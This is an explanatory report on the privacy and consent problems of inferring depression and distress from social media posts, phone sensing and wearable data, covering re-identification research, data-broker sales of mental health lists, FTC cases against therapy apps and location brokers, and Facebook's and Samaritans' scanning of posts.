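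Most of this reluctance came from people with some reason to want help. Ford and colleagues recruited partly through mental health charities, and 62% of respondents had experienced depressive symptoms serious enough to make them consider seeking help. On average, respondents agreed that such software might expose people as having depression, and they were less comfortable with a human reading their posts than with an algorithm doing so. The survey is small and dates from 2018, before most people had used an LLM. It asked only about charities, health services and advertisers, and respondents would probably have been less comfortable giving access to an employer.

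Roque and Felt (2025), in *Acceptability of Active and Passive Data Collection Methods for Mobile Health Research*, surveyed 1,489 adults in the United States. People were most willing to share data with an obvious connection to health, such as heart rate. Keystrokes, search history and location inside the home were among the data they were least willing to share. Asked to imagine a study lasting up to 100 days, they would take daily thinking tests for 57 days on average but carry a GPS sensor for only 37, even though developers often defend passive data collection as sparing people effort.

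About 70% of respondents expected to be able to delete everything they had contributed. They were mostly comfortable with researchers using the data for the original study or to develop treatments and algorithms, and mostly uncomfortable with unknown future uses. So people can accept ambitious uses when they are told what those uses are. The sample came from an online research panel, as in Priva-See, and few respondents were over 60.

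People who already receive mental health care may see more value in monitoring. In *Service Users' Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis*, 42.7% of respondents were comfortable with university researchers using passive data and 23.6% were uncomfortable. The remaining third were unsure or left the question blank, and a consent process shouldn't count them as willing.

### Are public posts fair to analyse?

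A developer could argue that none of this applies to public posts. Someone who posts a photo publicly has chosen to let strangers see it, and they are free to form opinions about it. A friend who notices that Anna's pictures have become gloomy doesn't need her consent, and may help her by asking how she is. If researchers had to ask every user, they would study only people who agreed, and the refusal rates suggest that this would bias the results. Software that detects distress might also reach some people whom nobody else would.

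*Transition from Depression to Suicidal Attempt in Young Adults* gives this argument some support. Over a year, its researchers direct-messaged 12,486 social media users whose posts had been recognised as suicidal, and 4,318 of them (34.58%) gave informed consent and completed an assessment without payment. Many people evidently didn't object to being contacted, or objected less than they wanted to take part. But the researchers asked for consent only after software had labelled these users. The two thirds who didn't take part had no say in being labelled, and their silence doesn't show how they felt about it.

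Publishing a photo isn't the same as disclosing a diagnosis. A classifier compares hundreds of a person's pictures with those of people known to have depression, which an ordinary viewer doesn't do. Anna can't predict the result by looking at her own feed, because how sad a photo seems has little to do with the colours the classifier links to depression. Ford and colleagues found that 11.5% of respondents shared their state of mind publicly on Facebook, while 75.4% shared it with friends only. Of the 44 who answered a question about posting when their mood was very low, 33 said they posted less than usual. People who deliberately keep their feelings out of public view haven't agreed to have them inferred from what they do post publicly.

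The comparison with a friend also fails because a score can be copied, stored and sold, and it looks more certain than a hunch. A friend's hunch normally stays with the friend, who knows Anna and can ask her how she is.

The argument that public posts are fair to analyze is strongest when the post states the condition. If someone writes publicly that they have depression, software that records this isn't inferring anything, though giving the information to an employer would still use it in a way the person may never have imagined. The argument is also fairly strong for research that reports only on large groups. It's weakest for a score attached to a named person who disclosed nothing. Studies often combine data from people who disclosed information about their mental health with data from people who didn't. Guntuku and colleagues obtained informed consent from the Twitter users they surveyed,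 and the Facebook users behind their language model had agreed to share their status updates. That model also scored 4,132 other people, who had answered no questionnaire.

### Teenagers

Researchers tend to exclude young people or add safeguards for them. *See and Read* (2019), a study of students' Instagram posts, gave volunteers a written explanation of its goals, the data and how they would be used, and excluded anyone under 18. *Nomophobia, Psychopathology, and Smartphone-Inferred Behaviors in Youth With Depression* monitored the phones of 41 people aged 16 to 25 in Melbourne. Their clinicians had to agree before the researchers contacted them. Participants had to understand phone tracking, and the study excluded anyone at high risk of suicide.

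A commercial app can ask a 14-year-old for the same access with a one-line prompt. The five elements are also harder to satisfy at that age. A parent may have to agree on the child's behalf, but may also be the person the teenager most wants to keep the result from. The form a parent signs should therefore make clear whether the parent will see the score, and the teenager should know this before typing anything on a monitored keyboard. Withdrawal needs the same care, since a 17-year-old may object to a decision someone else made for them at 13.

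Little of the evidence on attitudes comes from teenagers. Ford and colleagues accepted participants aged 16 and over, while Radway and colleagues and Roque and Felt surveyed only adults. None of these studies is good evidence that school pupils accept monitoring.

### People who appear in someone else's data

Consent can also fail when an inference is about someone other than the phone's user. In the Priva-See experiment, 9.6% of inferences concerned the user's family or a relationship, 2.2% concerned a child, and 23.9% applied to either the user or someone close to them. The LLM used a calendar entry that combined a name with the word "Ultrasound" to work out that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant. It concluded from the name of a children's genetics clinic in a contact list that the user, or someone close to them, had a child with a genetic condition. One participant, whose data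 showed a link to addiction recovery, objected because they didn't want it to be obvious who in their life was in recovery.

The software also attributes one person's traits to another. Priva-See described a participant as a horse owner or rider because of photos that showed their daughter. Of the inaccurate results, 11.9% were true of someone else. The equivalent error in a depression app would be scoring a father on the photos he takes of his withdrawn teenage son.

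Suppose Anna reads the invented employer's terms and decides not to install the app. Carla installs it and allows access to her calendar, which contains the entry "Cover for Anna, counselling, 3 pm". An LLM could draw a conclusion about Anna from this entry that is probably more reliable than anything it could infer from her photos. Android 17's contact picker would let Carla keep Anna's number out of the app, but it doesn't cover calendar entries. Declining to install the app was the clearest refusal Anna could give, and she has no permission of her own to withdraw.

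## Whether people can be identified after names are removed

Suppose the invented employer's supplier offers the app's records to a university. It deletes names, email addresses and staff numbers, gives each employee a random code and calls the file anonymous. The file still records Anna's movements, sleep and app use, so anyone who knows enough about her habits might identify her row.

Removing names from a dataset does not always prevent people from being identified. In 1997, Latanya Sweeney used the ZIP code, gender and date of birth of the governor of Massachusetts to find him in a medical file without names (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025, *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*). A data holder can delete fields like these or make them less precise. Behavioural data are harder to anonymise, because the routines that distinguish one person from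 another are also what researchers want to study.

### Four points in place and time

The standard result comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), a study of 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location only to the nearest phone mast and hour, but four such points were enough to single out the records of 95% of people. Researchers use *uniqueness* to mean the share of people whose record is the only one in the file that contains a given number of points picked at random from it.

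In the invented file, Carla remembers four ordinary things about Anna's week.

| What Carla remembers | Records that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10,000 |
| At the office on Monday at 8 am | 1,900 |
| At the library on Tuesday at 6 pm | 45 |
| Near her sister's flat on Saturday at 11 am | 3 |
| At the library again on Sunday at 3 pm | 1 |

Each fact fits many colleagues, but only Anna's record contains all four. If each fact were true of one person in 20 and the facts were unrelated, the expected number of colleagues who matched all four would be 10,000 × (1/20)⁴, or about 0.06. In practice such facts are related, since people who share an office often share a commute, so this kind of calculation somewhat overstates how unique a record is.

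Blurring the data gives limited protection. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser lose only about a fifth of their uniqueness. Four points don't always single out 95% of people, however. In phone data from Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75%, and further points raised that only to about 80%, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

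A unique record isn't yet an identified one. Someone still needs a name and enough points to go with it.

### Does a bigger file hide people?

El Emam and colleagues argued that such high figures come from files that are too small. They estimated that among 20 million people, only about 1% would be unique, because somebody else would probably share the same four points.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, measured how many people could be singled out in three months of phone records from a million people. Three location points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million. They also tested El Emam's method for estimating uniqueness in a larger population, which assumes that every non-unique record matches exactly one other. From the 86% uniqueness measured with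 two points among 200,000 people, the method predicts 30% for a million people, but the measured figure was about 70%.

That is a fairly good reply to the 1% estimate, but the main figure, that four points make 93% of 60 million people unique, comes from a statistical model. The model also gives 99% for 20 million people, slightly more than the 98% measured for one million, even though adding people can only lower uniqueness. When Farzanehfar and colleagues varied the model's inputs, the four-point figure for 20 million people ranged from 43% to 100%. Their lower bound for 60 million people is 22%, which would still leave about 13 million people with a unique record.

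### App use and calls

Some researchers have gone beyond measuring how unique records are and tried to match them. *Beyond Screen Time* (Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues, 2026) used logs from one sec, an app that interrupts people when they open apps they find distracting. The logs showed which of these apps someone tried to open and when, but not what they did inside them. The researchers split each person's log into an earlier and a later half, then used a program to look for the later half most similar to each earlier one.

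| Group | People | Right by chance | Right on first guess | Right within five guesses | First guess, from times alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, aged 14 to 25 | 262 | 0.38% | 21.76% | 41.98% | 13.74% |
| Denmark, aged 13 to 17 | 243 | 0.41% | 22.22% | 39.51% | 18.52% |
| Worldwide | 1,467 | 0.07% | 15.27% | 29.93% | 8.32% |

The last column matters most for a data holder who plans to delete the app names, because the times alone still identify some people. Time zones may explain part of the worldwide result, since the log recorded every event in universal time. An employer's staff in one city would share a time zone, but so did the Danish teenagers, and their times were the most revealing.

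Before the German study, one researcher's institution decided that the work needed no formal ethics vote because the data were "neither sensitive nor suitable for identifying individuals". The program found the right person about 57 times as often as chance would, but it was wrong almost four times in five. Because it always returned a match, a user couldn't tell correct matches from wrong ones.

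Calls and texts identify people more reliably, at least for someone who can also see their contacts' calls. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, studied 43,606 mobile subscribers. Their program learned each person's calling behaviour from one period and looked for the same person in another. It was right 52% of the time when it also used their contacts' calls, and 15% of the time with only the person's own calls and texts. A random guess would be right once in 43,606 tries.

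Routines last long enough that the program could still identify 24% of people after 20 weeks. For location profiles, *Expanding the attack surface* estimates that accuracy drops by just under one percentage point for each week between the two sets of data. Giving everyone a new random code each month therefore offers limited protection, because the matching relies on behaviour.

### Watches and wristbands

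The highest success rates come from wearables. *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 studies, in which programs typically identified the right person 86% to 100% of the time from 1 to 300 seconds of recording. In one study, a program identified people in a group of 34 with 99.2% accuracy from 30 seconds of wrist movement while typing, compared with 3% by chance. Another study reached 100% accuracy among 30 people from ten seconds of walking.

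These numbers need more caution than the ones for phones. Only four of the 72 studies had 100 or more participants, and the largest had 421. Chikwetu and colleagues included only studies that demonstrated identification or authentication, so failed attempts may be missing. Many of the original researchers wanted to build a login system, in which the wearer cooperates.

WristPrint is a more realistic test because it used wrist movements from everyday life. *Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026) reports that one day of its raw motion data was enough to re-identify people with 96% accuracy. *Slice it up* (Lange, Christen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the recordings came from 353 participants. Raw motion data contain many readings per second, so the 96% figure doesn't apply to daily step totals, which are far less detailed.

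### Posts and photos

LLMs have raised the risk of identification most for text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed the links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then had LLMs look for each person's account among about 89,000. The system could decline to answer, and when tuned so that 90% of the answers it gave were right, it found 55% of the accounts, while an older matching method found 0.1%. With only 1,000 accounts to choose from, it found 68%.

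In a separate test, an LLM with web search cost $1 to $4 per profile, cheap enough that it can be worth identifying ordinary people.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test may overstate the system's success, because people who link their forum account to their CV aren't hiding. Someone who writes about depression under a pseudonym probably takes more care to stay anonymous, but that is hard to keep up over years of posting. Among Reddit users who discussed films in two sets of forums, the system matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

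Diaries kept for mental health research have the same weakness. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (2026) warns that they accumulate unique details of a person's life, and that a verbatim excerpt can be traced to its writer even after researchers remove direct identifiers. Quoting a participant in a journal article to illustrate a symptom can therefore expose them.

People may be identifiable from photos without a matching program, because a friend can recognise a face or a kitchen. Reece and Danforth therefore couldn't promise their Instagram participants strict anonymity. At least three paid strangers looked at each photo in the rated sample, and the depressed group's photos in that sample all dated from within a year of the person's first diagnosis. The raters knew nothing about the participants' health or where the photos came from, which limited the harm if a rater recognised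 someone.

### A depression score in the same row

In most of these experiments, a correct match reveals where someone went or which apps they opened, but in a mental health dataset it also reveals their questionnaire answers. StudentLife, GLOBEM and College Experience all include such answers alongside phone data. *PULSE* (2026) describes attempts to pool several datasets of this kind so that models work on new groups. New ones keep appearing, such as the Vietnamese dataset that *Neurai-VN Benchmark* (2026) uses to compare models that classify mental health.

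Someone can learn about a person's mental health without finding their exact row in the data. If a program narrows Anna down to five rows, and all five have a high depression score, whoever ran it knows that her score is high. In a file where everyone has a diagnosis, as in the front-camera study, knowing that someone took part is enough to know that they have one.

Wrong matches also do harm. If a manager matches Ben to someone else's row, the manager will think that person's depression score is Ben's. This would be even harder for Ben to correct than a false label from the app, because officially the file contains nothing about him.

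Researchers also can't recall data once they have published it. A student who joined a study in 2018 accepted the risk of being identified as researchers understood it then, but anyone who kept a copy of the data can now apply newer methods to it.

### Who could hold a matching record?

Identifying a participant by matching requires two records, one of which includes their name. People who already deal with the participant are the most likely to have the named record. Lange and colleagues list insiders at the organisation that collects the data, strangers who find a workout the wearer has posted publicly, and anyone who obtains a leaked copy.

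Employers can hold enough other information to identify their staff in data without names. Chikwetu and colleagues describe a hypothetical employee who has HIV and hasn't told their employer, which finds out through data shared with a stroke study. The employer has door-badge times, shift rosters and holiday dates for all 10,000 staff. A file that is reasonably anonymous to a university in another country may not be anonymous to the personnel department, so the supplier shouldn't send it there just because the names have been removed.

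### How many candidates are there?

Identification becomes less accurate as the number of possible people grows, sometimes steeply. Rocher and colleagues developed a formula that predicts this drop. According to the formula, a method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% of the time among 1,000 would be right about 21% of the time among 10,000. They tested the formula on 476 accuracy curves, and its forecasts for groups ten times larger were typically off by about five percentage points.

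This is a strong objection to the wearables figures, because a 100% identification rate among 30 people proves little about a national dataset. It is much weaker for mental health research, where many datasets cover a few hundred people or fewer. Classmates of the StudentLife participants might well know who took part, so a test among a few dozen people is about the right size for that study.

The experiments are also easier than real searches because everyone they search for is in the file. Someone searching for a neighbour usually doesn't know whether the neighbour took part, so the base rate matters again. Suppose someone searches a file for 1,000 people, 50 of whom are in it, with a program that finds half of the participants and wrongly matches 2% of everyone else. The program would return 25 right matches and 19 wrong ones. A program can reduce these errors by answering less often.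 Lermen and colleagues estimated that, even if only one Reddit account in 10,000 had a match to find, their system could find about 9% of the matches and be right in 90% of its answers.

### How long is the trace?

Longer records identify more people, but each added hour makes less difference. In *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, two hours of browsing data were enough to re-identify 65% of people, and four hours were enough for 76%. After six hours, each further hour added about two percentage points. Because most of the risk comes from the first few hours, cutting a record from five years to one may do little to protect people. Cutting it to a few hours would make it useless for studying mood.

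A long record also increases the risk of identification because it is more likely to overlap with information the other party has. Carla's four memories of Anna would probably fall within a record of several years, but they wouldn't help her identify Anna in a file that covers a different month unless she could recognise Anna's routine.

### Few known attacks

Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, distinguish recognising that two records come from the same person, which they call "pseudo-reidentification", from learning who that person is. Often only the researchers who ran the study have the names, so Hallaj and colleagues consider the risk of re-identification by outsiders low but not negligible.

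Most known cases of people being identified after names were removed involve data other than social media photos or phone-sensing data. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* lists Netflix ratings, New York taxi journeys and Riga transport tickets. The pages of research on phone sensing and depression contain no confirmed case of an outsider identifying a participant. Lange and colleagues cite a review in which 72.7% of re-identification attacks between 2009 and 2016 succeeded, but that figure covers only reported attacks and doesn't measure how often people attempt them.

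The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because someone who looks up a job applicant has no reason to announce it, and the applicant would rarely find out. There is also now an example close to ordinary research data, a set of interviews with 125 scientists that the AI company Anthropic published after removing some details to protect them. Lermen and colleagues ran their system on 33 of the transcripts and, after checking the matches by hand, believe it correctly named nine of the scientists and wrongly named two, though they can't be certain. Scientists are easier to find than most people because their projects appear in published papers, but the participants had been promised some privacy, and the method needed little more than a web search.

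### What access agreements add

Many research files aren't open to everyone. Hallaj and colleagues describe three ways of sharing data. Open sharing lets anyone download the data, sometimes after registering. Controlled access requires a committee to review each application, and users may have to sign an agreement. An enclave lets approved researchers analyse the data on a secure system without taking a copy away.

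Agreements that ban re-identification probably deter most academics, who could lose their careers and grants. But most of these agreements include no process for enforcing the ban, according to Nebeker and colleagues. Penalties tend to be limited to research funding, so they don't reach people outside the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Since 2023 the NIH has required the researchers it funds to plan for sharing their data. Its policy allows restrictions on sharing for privacy reasons but includes no guidance on judging the risk from detailed sensor data.

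Withholding all the data would have drawbacks too, and both Nebeker and colleagues and Chikwetu and colleagues argue against it. The evidence that depression models fail from one year to the next came from the GLOBEM files, and outside teams can repeat that test only if they have access to the data. An ethics board could reasonably allow access for that purpose but refuse a public download, provided that someone is responsible for checking how users handle the data and has the power to act when they break the rules.

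## How apps, platforms and data brokers use signs of distress

The records companies exchange often still include an email address or a phone's advertising ID, so the companies don't need to re-identify anyone. An app can share signs of a user's distress in such records with an advertising platform or data broker, which can then pass them to a buyer.

An app supplier that wants to know whether its adverts bring in new users can add tracking code from an advertising platform to its app. The code sends the platform a record whenever someone opens a screen or finishes a form, along with an identifier for the phone or the person. If a user opens a screen called "Trouble sleeping?", the platform can learn this and show them adverts for sleeping pills. The supplier hasn't sold any data, and may not think of this as sharing health data.

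### BetterHelp and Cerebral

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, accused two online therapy companies of passing on data in a similar way. Both settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. BetterHelp said its settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing (Fortune, 2023).

BetterHelp asks people who want counselling to first fill in a questionnaire about depression, suicidal thoughts, medication and earlier therapy. The company promised that the answers would "stay private between you and your counselor", a line Fair quotes in an article for the FTC. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp nevertheless gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. The table combines figures from Fair and the legal news site JD Supra, and the groups probably overlap.

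| What BetterHelp passed on | To | People |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses of all current and former clients, 2017 | Facebook | Nearly 2 million |
| Lists of email addresses, 2017 to 2018 | Facebook | Over 7 million |
| Whether the person had been in therapy before | Facebook | 1.5 million |
| Email and internet addresses of former visitors | Snapchat | About 5.6 million |

According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BetterHelp hashed the email addresses as a precaution, turning each one into an unreadable string of characters. But the same address always produces the same string, so a platform can hash its own users' addresses and look for matches. Facebook matched over 4 million of the 7 million people to their accounts.

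The FTC considered the addresses health information even without the questionnaire answers, because they showed that their owners were looking for mental health services. That reasoning is strong for a therapy company but weaker for the hypothetical employer's app, which is open to all staff. However, a list of the people who opened the app's low-mood page would be just as revealing.

BetterHelp also asked Facebook to show its adverts to people who resembled its past therapy users, who could include people who had never visited BetterHelp. The FTC said that this brought in tens of thousands of paying customers and millions of dollars. The FTC also alleged that BetterHelp set no limits on what the platforms did with the data, which left Facebook free to use it for its own research and to improve its advertising. The case against BetterHelp didn't settle whether Facebook did anything more with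 the therapy histories.

According to the FTC, the final order of July 2023 bans BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising and requires it to tell the platforms to delete the data they received. BetterHelp also had to pay $7.8 million in partial refunds, which went only to people who had paid for counselling. That is about a dollar for each of the more than 7 million people whose information it allegedly shared.

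Cerebral, best known for counselling and prescriptions for conditions like anxiety and depression (The Markup, 2024), used tracking code. The FTC alleged that tools on its website and apps sent information about nearly 3.2 million people, including names, home addresses, and medical and prescription histories, to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. Cerebral also mailed promotional cards without envelopes to more than 6,000 patients, and the wording apparently revealed their diagnoses to anyone who handled the cards. For much of 2021, it failed to block former employees from patients' records.

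Cerebral agreed in April 2024 to an order that permanently bans it from using health information for most advertising. It agreed to pay more than $7 million, but nearly $5.1 million of that was for refunds over its cancellation practices. It had to pay only $2 million of the $10 million penalty for the privacy and other charges because it couldn't afford the rest.

These settlements don't seem to have ended the practice. In July 2026 the FTC sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers, alleging that it had shared health data with Meta and Snap, the owners of Facebook and Snapchat (CBS News, *FTC sues Hims & Hers, alleging it shared people's health data*, 2026). Five states joined the lawsuit in November (FTC, 2026). The company calls the claims "baseless" (Hughes, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*, 2026). The allegations concern health information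 generally, so the case is better evidence about telehealth advertising than about depression.

### Buying a list of people with depression

Data brokers may sell lists of people, whereas advertising platforms usually keep their data and sell access to an audience. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data*, Kim (2023), a researcher at Duke University, tried to find out how easily someone could buy such a list. She found brokers through web searches such as "mental health data for sale", told them she was a researcher and asked about data on people with depression and anxiety.

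Of the 37 brokers she contacted, 26 responded and 11 (30%) were willing and apparently able to sell health data. She had searched for sellers of such data, so the 30% figure can't be generalized to all brokers, but the results show that an ordinary buyer with a search engine could find several sellers.

| Offer | Price |
|---|---|
| "Ailment Contacts", at least 5,000 records | $275 per 1,000 |
| 10,000 records | $2,000, or 20 cents each |
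| 435,780 records | 6 cents each, or about $26,000 |
| One broker's annual licence | $15,000, reduced from $20,000 |
| Other subscriptions and licences | $75,000 to $100,000 or more a year |

Kim's summary gives the first price as $275 for all 5,000 records, so one of her two figures must be wrong. The cheap records were also "aggregated", and brokers often did not make clear whether that meant names, households or only counts. But at least one firm, which Kim calls data broker 4, explicitly advertised the names and postal addresses of people with depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and other conditions. It directed her to lists called "Anxiety Sufferers" and "Consumers with Clinical Depression in the United States", and was willing to work within her budget of $2,500.

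All ten data brokers who stayed in contact asked the researcher what she wanted the data for, but none seemed to check her answer. Data broker 4 also insisted on approving the letter she would send to people on the list, even though she wanted the data only for research. It rejected her first draft, which told recipients that someone at their address might have been diagnosed with depression or anxiety, because the letter mentioned ailments. Her second draft only offered to connect the household with mental health resources. The rule against mentioning ailments spares people a blunt letter, but it also prevents them from finding out that they are on the list.

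Data broker 7 came closest to selling an inferred label. It offered "ailment predictions" that it said were 77% to 85% accurate when compared with pharmaceutical data, but it didn't explain how it calculated those figures. If both recall and specificity were 77% to 85%, and 8% of people had the condition, only 23% to 33% of the people on the list would have it. That might be accurate enough for a buyer sending out adverts. But a stranger could also buy the name of someone like Ben as a depressed person, and he'd have no obvious way to find out. Only four of the ten brokers' privacy policies gave people access to their own information.

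Kim's evidence has limits. She promised some brokers confidentiality, so nobody else can check what those firms offered, and a salesperson's promise doesn't prove that the data existed or were accurate. The research is also several years old, as she based the report on her student thesis, *Your Mental Health Data is For Sale!* (Kim, 2021), dated December 2021. But regulators have since confirmed that firms sell lists of ill people.

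### Datamasters

One of those firms, the Texas company Datamasters, admits in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025) that it bought and resold personal information about millions of people, sorted by categories that included health condition. Its "Ailments" category had 13.5 million postal addresses, 6.5 million phone numbers and 2.9 million email addresses. The company offered 435,245 postal addresses under Alzheimer's disease and 133,142 under addiction. Anyone could also buy its whole consumer database, 219 million records with 350 fields each, for $9,500.

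Datamasters first told the agency it didn't do business in California. Investigators then pointed to a spreadsheet on its website that advertised records of 204,218 students in the state. The company's owner later said it had filled orders for nationwide lists without removing Californians, but withdrew the statement after hiring a lawyer.

The order fined Datamasters $45,000 for failing to register as a data broker by 31 January 2025, not for selling lists of people with Alzheimer's disease. The fine was less than the price of five copies of the company's consumer database. The order also made Datamasters stop selling Californians' data, but this doesn't protect people with Alzheimer's in other states, such as Texas.

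The agency, now called CalPrivacy, has continued to bring such cases. In September 2026 it announced a $36,400 fine for SalesIntel Research, another broker that registered late (CalPrivacy, 2026). SalesIntel sells predictions about people's career changes and a product that identifies visitors to a client's website. Californians can now ask all registered brokers to delete their data with one request, but people have less reason to do so if they don't know that a list exists.

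### Location data and the "new parents" segment

Location data can reveal illness without a questionnaire or a prescription. The FTC's *Complaint* against the location data broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel describes how this worked.

1. Apps and advertising systems recorded where phones were. Gravy bought the records from other suppliers and claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices.
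2. Each record carried a latitude and longitude, a time and the phone's advertising number. The coordinates could be precise to about a metre.
3. Gravy drew boundaries around places and listed the phones that had been inside them. For one client it identified phones at events about breast cancer.
4. It sorted phones into more than 1,100 "audience segments", such as "Early Risers" and "Women's Health".
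5. Clients could buy a segment, raw location records, or a list of every segment that applied to one phone.

Gravy's data could be linked to people even without their names, because other companies sell services that match advertising IDs to names, addresses and phone numbers. The FTC said that at least one of Gravy's suppliers advertised such a service.

Ben's phone could well have ended up in the segment "New Parents/Expecting", which Gravy built partly from phones at birthing classes and support groups for new parents. A buyer with both this correct label and his incorrect depression score could see that a new baby probably explained his broken nights, but nothing would require the buyer to check. The same method could produce a list of phones that spend an hour a week at a psychiatrist's address, though none of the segments the FTC gave as examples concerned mental health.

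Few phone owners could have known about this. One supplier showed Gravy the screen where its users agreed to share their location. The screen read "Let's get you some cash" and explained that the app would find nearby shops and offers, but it didn't mention data brokers or the government agencies to which Venntel sold access. The FTC alleged that Gravy kept using data from suppliers who refused to show their consent screens.

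In January 2025, the FTC (2025) announced the final order, which bans the two companies from selling or using sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement. The protected places include psychiatric facilities, according to The Record. The terms the FTC proposed a month earlier also required the companies to delete their historic location data unless they de-identified it, made it non-sensitive or had people's consent.

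Some of that data may already have been stolen. Gravy's parent company told Norway's data protection authority that a hacker had contacted Gravy on 4 January 2025, claiming to have entered its cloud storage with a stolen access key. The Record's *Major location data broker reports hack to Norwegian authorities* says that the company confirmed the theft of some files but was still investigating whether they contained personal data. A published sample held more than 30 million locations, according to TechRadar's *Privacy of millions worldwide compromised as huge data location broker got hacked*. The hacker claimed to have 10 terabytes in total, but this is unverified.

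The files named thousands of apps, among them Candy Crush, Tinder and pregnancy trackers. 404 Media reports that the data probably came from advertising auctions, often without the app makers' knowledge. An app with space for an advert can offer it to many bidders at once and send them details of the phone to help them decide what to pay. A bidder can keep the details even if it loses. The invented supplier could therefore promise in good faith that it never sells location data and still leak it through the adverts in its free version.

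People may also be less likely to hear about such leaks from the apps themselves. The FTC has since rescinded a policy that required health apps and smart devices to warn users about breaches of their medical data, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*.

The final buyers of this data are the hardest part of the trade to document. Radway and colleagues cite uses well beyond advertising, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits and tracking the medical and financial histories of serving soldiers. In the cases above, the signs of distress came from questionnaires, prescriptions, shopping data and places visited. A depression score calculated from someone's photos or typing could be sold in the same way, but no such sale is documented in these cases.

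### What Facebook knew about teenagers' moods

Social media platforms can find signs of distress in their own users' posts, without buying data. In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* described a leaked document that Facebook executives in Australia had prepared for a large bank. According to the newspaper, the document explained how Facebook could use posts, photos and other activity to tell when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". The document covered 6.4 million young people in Australia and New Zealand, some of them still at school.

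Facebook replied that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that a researcher had analysed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target adverts. It also admitted that the research hadn't gone through its normal review.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, renewed the accusation in April 2025 in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. She said the company had identified when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and had shared this with advertisers. For example, she said, if a girl deleted a selfie, that might be taken as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

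Wynn-Williams testified under oath and was working at Facebook when the document leaked, so her account is stronger evidence than a rumour. But she left in 2017, had just published a memoir highly critical of the company when she testified, and didn't provide records of adverts that teenagers received after deleting photos. The leaked document is good evidence that Facebook staff thought teenagers' moods would interest an advertiser, but much weaker evidence that Facebook used those moods to target adverts.

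Meta's denial also leaves open a less direct form of targeting. Even if advertisers cannot select "insecure teenagers" as an audience, an automated system that predicts when people are most likely to buy could learn to use a deleted photo as a signal, without anyone labelling the user insecure. Checking whether this happened would require records of which adverts appeared, to whom and after what activity, and Meta holds those records.

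### Samaritans Radar

Charities and platforms have also scanned posts to help people. On 29 October 2014 Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched a free Twitter app called Samaritans Radar. Once a user signed up, the app scanned the tweets of everyone they followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed the user a link to the tweet and advice on how to respond.

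Alerting people to friends' worrying tweets has some merit, because a friend can easily miss a tweet sent at three in the morning, and a message from a friend is probably more welcome than one from a stranger. Samaritans also pointed out that the tweets were already public.

The people whose tweets the Samaritans app scanned hadn't signed up and weren't notified. Anyone, including a stalker or an abusive former partner, could follow someone on Twitter and have the app alert them when that person was at their lowest. Some Twitter users who wrote openly about their mental health said they would now write less, and so would have lost support they already had. At first, people could opt out only if they had heard of the app and gave the charity their account name.

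Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after its launch, and later closed it permanently. A little over 3,000 people had signed up, but the app had covered more than 1.6 million accounts, so it monitored about 500 people who hadn't agreed for each one who had. It didn't run long enough to show whether it had helped anyone.

### Facebook's suicide-prevention scanning

Facebook's own system has lasted much longer. It began testing automated detection of suicidal posts in the United States in early 2017 and extended it to other countries that November. Software scores posts, live videos and their comments. A comment such as "Are you OK?" can be a stronger sign than the post itself, because friends know when something is out of character. The software sends the most worrying cases to human reviewers, who can show the person helpline numbers or, if they think the danger is immediate,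 contact the emergency services. Police then often visit the person at home for a welfare check.

Human review is necessary because immediate danger is so rare. If ten of a million posts came from people in immediate danger, a classifier with 90% recall and 99.9% specificity, far better than any in the depression studies, would find nine of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Reviewers can discard most of the false flags, but this means strangers read about 1,000 people's posts for signs of suicide risk.

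Facebook said in November 2017 that its detection work had led to more than 100 welfare checks in a month. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people over the previous year. Some of those people may well be alive because of this work. A system that detects someone in distress during a live video can lead to help sooner than a friend who reads the post the next morning.

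These figures count visits but don't show how many people were in danger, how many had already been reported by friends, or what happened to them afterwards. In the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019, Ian Barnett and John Torous argued that Facebook was in effect practising public health and should meet the same standards, including consent and published evidence of benefit and harm. Zuckerberg's figure doesn't show whether users consented or whether the visits helped or harmed them.

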